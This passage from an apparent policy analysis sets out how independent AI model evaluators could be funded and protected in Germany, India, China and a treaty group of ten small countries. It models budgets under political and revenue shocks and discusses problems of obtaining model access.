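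China could set up the evaluator through a State Council regulation, as it did for environmental monitoring. The central government would pay €12 million under a multi-year programme, and developers would pay €6 million into a central fund. China already has a legal category for such charges, called government funds, which includes an electricity surcharge that supports renewable energy. The finance ministry would collect the money, and officials would assign the testing teams at random.

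Local governments should have no role. Hangzhou is home to both Alibaba and DeepSeek, so its officials have much the same reason to want good test scores as Linfen's officials had to want clean air readings. Contracts should also bar the testing teams from doing other work for developers or the developers' home cities.

None of this would make the evaluator independent of the Communist Party. The remaining €2 million would go to a separate partner abroad, perhaps in Singapore, funded by foreign governments. The partner would repeat a random sample of the tests on models whose weights anyone can download, and publish its results without seeking the Chinese government's approval. It could employ about six technical staff and test two models thoroughly. The partner would lose most of its value as a check if Chinese developers stopped publishing weights.

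#### Ten small countries

A country of 5 million people could hardly justify an evaluator of this size, but ten such countries could set one up by treaty. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has a similar arrangement, in which member states contribute according to national income and share the forecasts.

| Source | Each country's share |
|---|---|
| One-off endowment payment | €10 million |
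| Yearly treaty contribution | €0.8 million |
| Yearly levy on local AI revenue | €0.6 million |
| Yearly subscriptions from ten public bodies or banks | €0.3 million |

The levy figure assumes that each country has as much AI-platform revenue per person as Germany, about €37, and charges the same 0.32 per cent. A country with a quarter of that revenue would raise only €150,000, so a poorer group would need larger treaty contributions or a smaller evaluator. Each parliament would have to pass the levy separately, preferably with identical wording so that developers could not play one country off against another.

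### What remains after a shock

A hostile minister can stop grants and government contracts but cannot change a statute or reclaim a foundation's capital. A hostile parliamentary majority can also repeal the levy. For the ten small countries, the political test assumes that one government leaves and stops all its yearly payments. The access test assumes that a developer with half the local AI revenue also stops selling to those countries rather than accept testing.

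| Yearly budget left, € million | Germany | India | China | Ten small countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers turn hostile | 16 | 12 | 2 | 18.3 |
| Parliament also repeals the levy | 6 | 6 | 2 | 18.3 |
| A developer refuses access | 20 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| Levy income halves | 15 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

The shared evaluator is the least vulnerable to a single hostile government, and would keep €14.9 million even if three of the ten governments left. Germany's evaluator would survive a repeal of the levy, but would be somewhat smaller than METR was in 2024. India's would have as much left as Germany's, or only €3 million if the government also blocked its foreign contracts. In China, only the foreign partner's money is safe.

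#### Cutting the number of models

If Germany's levy income halved, the evaluator would have to save €5 million. It could do so without mass redundancies:

- test five models instead of ten, saving €2.2 million in tokens and €0.5 million in back-checks
- run half as many human comparison tests, saving €0.75 million
- stop adding to the reserve, saving €1 million
- leave four technical posts vacant, saving €0.7 million.

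To save money, the evaluator should test five models properly and name the five it left out, rather than test all ten with fewer tokens each. When the AI Security Institute raised its limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens a task, its estimate of the longest cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete rose from about two hours to 14. With too low a limit, an evaluator might report that a dangerous ability was absent when it had only stopped the test too early.

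Five years of payments into the reserve would also cover one year of the shortfall. A levy with a fixed yield would avoid the cut altogether, but its rate would have to double to about 0.65 per cent.

#### When the money arrives but the model does not

If a developer refuses access, most of the budgets still hold, but the evaluator can test a model only after its release, and often only in a restricted form. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 with safeguards that pass many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. An evaluator who asks about a dangerous virus as an ordinary customer may therefore be testing one of those models instead. Such tests help check whether the safeguards work, but not what Fable 5.2 could do without them. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days by default, which is awkward for an evaluator that wants to keep its questions secret.

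Germany has the best legal route to model access, because the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The German evaluator could offer to do that work. China can compel its own developers to give access, but not American ones. India and the small countries could make access a condition of government purchases, although a developer that earned little from them might decline. Those countries could still spend their budgets on testing publicly available products in local languages and on paying a few staff to work with a foreign institute that has access to unreleased models.

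#### Two shocks at once

A slump would also reduce tax revenue, so ministers might cut grants in the same year that levy income fell. If Germany's evaluator lost its €4 million contract and half its levy income, it would have €11 million left. India's would have €9 million after losing its grant and half the income from its charge, or about 58 per cent of the cheaper budget based on lower salaries. Both evaluators could keep a core team for a year or two, but they would have to drop most of their testing of new models unless they had built up a reserve.
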